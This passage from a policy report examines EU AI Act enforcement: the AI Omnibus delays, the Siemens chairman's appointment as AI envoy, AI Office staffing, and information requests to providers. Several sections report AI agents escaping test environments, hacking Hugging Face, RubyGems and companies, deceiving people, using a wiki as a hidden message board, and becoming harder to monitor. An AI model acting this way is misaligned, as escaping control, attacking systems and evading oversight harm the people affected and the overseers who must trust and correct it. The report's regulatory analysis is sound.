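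Virkkunen replied that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite US resistance. In the speech that Uuk summarises, she acknowledged Washington's worry about innovation but argued, much as Sioli does, that well-designed regulation creates the trust that innovation needs. She pointed to incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people, and said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. The EU has also backed a Finnish-Norwegian proposal, signed by 20 more countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. In September, von der Leyen had called for slowing the development of the most advanced models, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

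It is unclear how far the Commission would regulate without the United States. The New York Times, in an article that Uuk also summarises, reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to tighten regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical costs if other countries did not follow. If American pressure has influenced GPAI regulation, it may have done so by discouraging new rules, which is much harder to observe than a postponed deadline.

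### What companies gained from the AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described it partly as an attempt to head off criticism from large technology companies. A week earlier, Euronews (2025) noted that the Commission had repeatedly denied giving in to external pressure over possible delays. In the proposal, the Commission said it was acting because the standards, guidance and compliance tools for the high-risk rules were late, which would raise costs for businesses and public authorities. It also wanted to extend relief for small companies, such as simpler technical documentation, to somewhat larger ones.

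The missing standards were a real problem and had been Virkkunen's stated condition for a pause since the summer. Lobbying may still have influenced the delay, since the Commission could have issued interim guidance instead. Industry also wanted more than a delay. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, thought postponement necessary but complained in its *AI omnibus* (2026) that the proposal missed the core issue. Business groups said that manufacturers faced "a double or even triple layer of regulation", because product-safety laws already covered their machines and devices (ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*).

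Ten national governments, including those of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, also urged the EU to clarify how its AI rules overlap with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, appeared with Siemens executives and called for freeing industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket". Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and gave final approval in June.

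The law delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It also removed machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into machinery law, which leaves workers' protection uncertain until then. Their example is a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to explain why.

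The executives who wanted a two-year delay therefore got 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and none for GPAI models, for which enforcement began on schedule in August 2026. European manufacturers, supported by national governments with votes in the Council, gained more than the American providers that Washington supported. This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge that the Commission gave in to the United States, though it doesn't show that lobbying failed.

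Virkkunen presented the deal as proof that Europe could keep its rules and make them workable for industry, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry called the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, judged the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

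The argument with Washington continued after the Commission proposed simplifying the rules. EPIC (2026), an American digital-rights group, joined other organisations in warning European leaders that US officials were citing the proposal as evidence that EU laws did not work well.

### The chairman of Siemens as AI envoy

On 3 June 2026, less than a month after the deal, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which had signed the pause letter and lobbied for the machinery exemption. He advises von der Leyen and Virkkunen and has no part in supervising GPAI providers, so critics of the appointment faulted the Commission's leadership rather than Sioli or her Office.

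Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak told Haeck (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, that companies like Siemens had fought against AI rules for themselves and "now they get to decide how we are going to integrate AI". Forty-one centre-left MEPs led by Brando Benifei asked the Commission to publish AI Envoy Snabe's mandate, his declaration of interests and the full conflict-of-interest assessment. On 10 June, in The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke his appointment. They objected to his Siemens post and to his seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres, and the investment fund Temasek.

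The Commission answered that it had checked Snabe for conflicts of interest and found none. His post as AI envoy is unpaid and runs until March 2027, and he agreed to suspend his roles at Google Cloud and C3.ai, an American AI company, but not at Siemens. "The Commission is fully behind the AI Act," said Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, as quoted in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026). He said the envoy was there "for the other side", meaning innovation. Another spokesperson, Balazs Ujvari, promised robust safeguards but would not describe them, citing data protection. The Commission also said that Snabe would deal only with innovation and not with legislation or regulation, according to *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special envoy as a problem* (Cuomo, 2026).

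That last assurance is hard to reconcile with the appointment. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* gives him a role in ensuring "coherence between technological innovation and the EU's legislative framework", and extends his advice to large language models. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reported that his blueprint of 30 November 2026 listed simplified rules among four conditions for faster progress. Recommending simpler rules is advice on regulation, even though it is not drafting them.

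The campaign groups had received no answer by 10 September, when the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to reply to them, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). The Commission has said that it cannot release documents from its conflict-of-interest assessment (MLex, *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*), so nobody outside the Commission can check whether the assessment was sound.

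## Staff, technical capacity and the first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, test models and prepare fines. Axel Voss, one of the MEPs who negotiated the AI Act, warned in 2024 that the Office would not have enough people to use that power.

### How many people work there

Some published staff figures count the whole Office, while others count only the AI safety unit, which deals with the models that carry systemic risk. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) put the whole Office at about 85 people in December 2024, with about 30 working on the AI Act. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported more than 125 staff across the whole Office and a plan to recruit another 35 by the end of the year.

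Virkkunen gave newer figures in June 2026 in answer to the Polish MEP Piotr Müller. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, she said the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. If all 35 recruits had arrived and nobody had left, the total would have been about 160, so the Office seems to have hired fewer people than planned or lost some staff.

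A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure for the safety unit. According to Uuk, the New York Times put the unit at about 40 people in September. A few arrivals or departures could explain the small difference.

On 31 July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In late August, *L’AI Office si rafforza* (De Biase, 2026) described a call for 40 hires. The Office wanted engineers, lawyers and administrators, as well as social scientists and forecasters who could use game theory to model competition between companies. These may be largely the same posts as the 38 reported in July, and neither figure shows how many of the new staff will go to the safety unit.

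Voss wanted more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone by the end of 2025. He based the number on the 200 staff Virkkunen had promised for enforcing the Digital Services Act, rather than on a count of the AI Office's tasks. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030. Even that is more than the roughly 140 people who worked in the whole Office in June 2026, including the units that promote AI.

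The AI Omnibus also added to the Office's workload by making it responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model and for those inside the largest platforms and search engines. Christoph expected these tasks to make the shortage worse.

The public replies on staffing have come mainly from Virkkunen rather than Sioli. She told Müller that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports DG CONNECT and its specialised cybersecurity unit. ENISA's help is relevant to hacking risks, but less so to the other risks in the Code, such as biological weapons or harmful manipulation.

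### What slows hiring

Recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, Transformer found, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who works on the AI Act, said such salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. Technical staff at leading AI companies can get pay packages worth millions. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave little room to attract people from the private sector.

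Hiring procedures take months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that works to reduce risks from AI. Staff must also be EU citizens. There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, which Baneth thought was a political wish rather than a formal rule. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that the pool of European AI talent was already very small, and that many in it preferred the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

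Sioli can do little about most of this. The pay scales and the citizenship requirement apply across the Commission, so complaints about them are better addressed to the Commission's leadership and the EU's legislators. The Office has also managed to hire some well-qualified people for its safety unit, such as Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AI Security Institute.

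Critics most often compare the AI Office with that institute, which had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Transformer reported that the institute started with £100 million, against €46.5 million for the AI Office. The institute can pay more than ordinary civil-service rates and hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. At least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025. Uuk found it "hard to understand" why the EU was so much less ambitious.

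But the UK institute studies and tests models and has no equivalent of the AI Act to enforce. The AI Office also needs lawyers who can prepare a decision that will withstand a court challenge. The fairest comparison is probably between the institute's 90 technical staff and the 40 or so people in the safety unit. Britain is still well ahead on that measure, but by much less than the fivefold gap Voss described in 2024, when he compared all of the institute's staff with the 30 people working on the AI Act.

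### The scientific adviser and the head of the safety unit

Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Commission announced its choice, Alessandro Abate, at the end of July 2026 in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Abate is a professor of computer science at Oxford who works on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems.

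Petropoulos and Reddel had asked for a top outside scientist instead of someone already known in the EU institutions, and Abate's appointment largely meets that request. But it came about 19 months after the deadline and a few days before enforcement began, so the Office had no lead adviser throughout the drafting of the Code and the first year of GPAI duties. His job covers "innovation and adoption" as well as testing and evaluation, so he shares the Office's double mandate.

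The Scientific Panel had recently held its first meeting. Its 60 independent experts add a good deal of knowledge but don't replace full-time investigators.

The safety unit had no head in autumn 2025, more than a year after the first reports about who might get the job. It is unclear whether the Commission has filled the post since.

### Who got access to Anthropic's model

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which has unusually strong hacking abilities, raised the question of whether the EU could examine such a model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in May that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access to its own model, according to the American radio station KFGO. He said exchanges with Anthropic were good but had not reached the point where he could speculate about access. The Commission had not yet decided which body would receive access. According to The Decoder's *The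 EU wants to regulate AI*, Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and DG CONNECT as candidates.

By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency now had access to a newer version, Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

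In this story, "the EU" refers to its cybersecurity agency, which cannot order a provider to do anything under the AI Act. The delay is weaker evidence against the AI Office than the headline suggests, because the Office had no legal right to demand access for most of those three months. Virkkunen had pointed out in June that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the Office's powers began in August. A fairer test is whether the Office itself uses that right, and there has been no public sign that it has.

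### Models that escaped from their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests.

Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both providers had informed them of these incidents "bilaterally before they become public", Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One of the officials said the incidents highlighted the importance of developers' own monitoring.

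Later cases make this early warning look less dependable. On 11 September researchers described how OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software package service, in May. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit the incident report the AI Act required. OpenAI did report another case, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the case for weeks before confirming it publicly.

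By then Regnier's tone had become sharper. On 11 September he said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. A few days later, when a journalist asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

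Voss disagreed, telling a Politico podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. He belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as opposition politics. The MEP Brando Benifei told Soares that the Office already had the necessary legal powers, and he wanted the Commission to give it the political backing, money and expertise "to act immediately".

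### Whether the AI Act covers testing

Not everyone shares Benifei's confidence about the legal powers. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting duty. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. In his view, using the Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

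The Commission replies that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Article 55 of the Act supports this reading, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The sceptics can point to the Act's definition of a GPAI model, which leaves out models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

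The European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* offers a simpler argument about that breach. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released in Europe, so OpenAI already had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. An exemption for work before release is hard to apply to a model that customers can already buy. This seems to be the Commission's strongest argument, though OpenAI could reply that the test itself was research, and it would not settle the case of a model that no customer has used.

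The dispute also affects how effective the threat of a recall is, because the Commission cannot withdraw a model that never entered the EU market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin sees market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools, but warns that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He would rather regulators check whether signatories are keeping their promises under the Code and specify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its provider fixes the safety problem.

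### What the Office has asked the companies

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received a request.

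Most of these requests seem to have been about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and some of the most advanced developers about safety. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. In the safety requests, the Office asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release.

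Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the safety requests, but told Euractiv that some providers had not received one because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Christoph had suggested in May that the Office send requests to every signatory of the Code, to establish a routine and find gaps early. Sending fewer requests is understandable for a small team, but in August it left outsiders unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in the news, had received any formal demand.

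By October, the Office had sent formal requests to both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. The move to formal requests matters legally because the Commission can fine a provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers to one.

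In a further request in November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response, according to a report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The questions are specific, and the last one suggests that someone at the Commission is following the technical research closely.

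By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had not announced any model evaluations under Article 92, formal proceedings against GPAI providers or fines. The Digital Services Act provides a rough comparison. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but fined nobody in the first year. By that standard, the absence of fines is normal, but the Commission looks a little slow to open formal proceedings, though the Digital Services Act team was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

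Uuk wrote that information requests were a necessary start but "not enough to enforce the AI Act". The AI policy organisations Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA took the same view in an open letter to the European Council in November, joined by the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked EU leaders to have the requests followed up with the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and to back a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

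They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as those about computing power and test results. The Office needs only a modest staff to write to 30 companies, but it needs engineers with access to the models to check whether the answers are true. The Commission has created other sources of information, including a secure channel for whistleblowers and one for companies that build products on GPAI models. A tip from an employee could show the Office where to look, but its own staff or hired experts would still have to do the testing.
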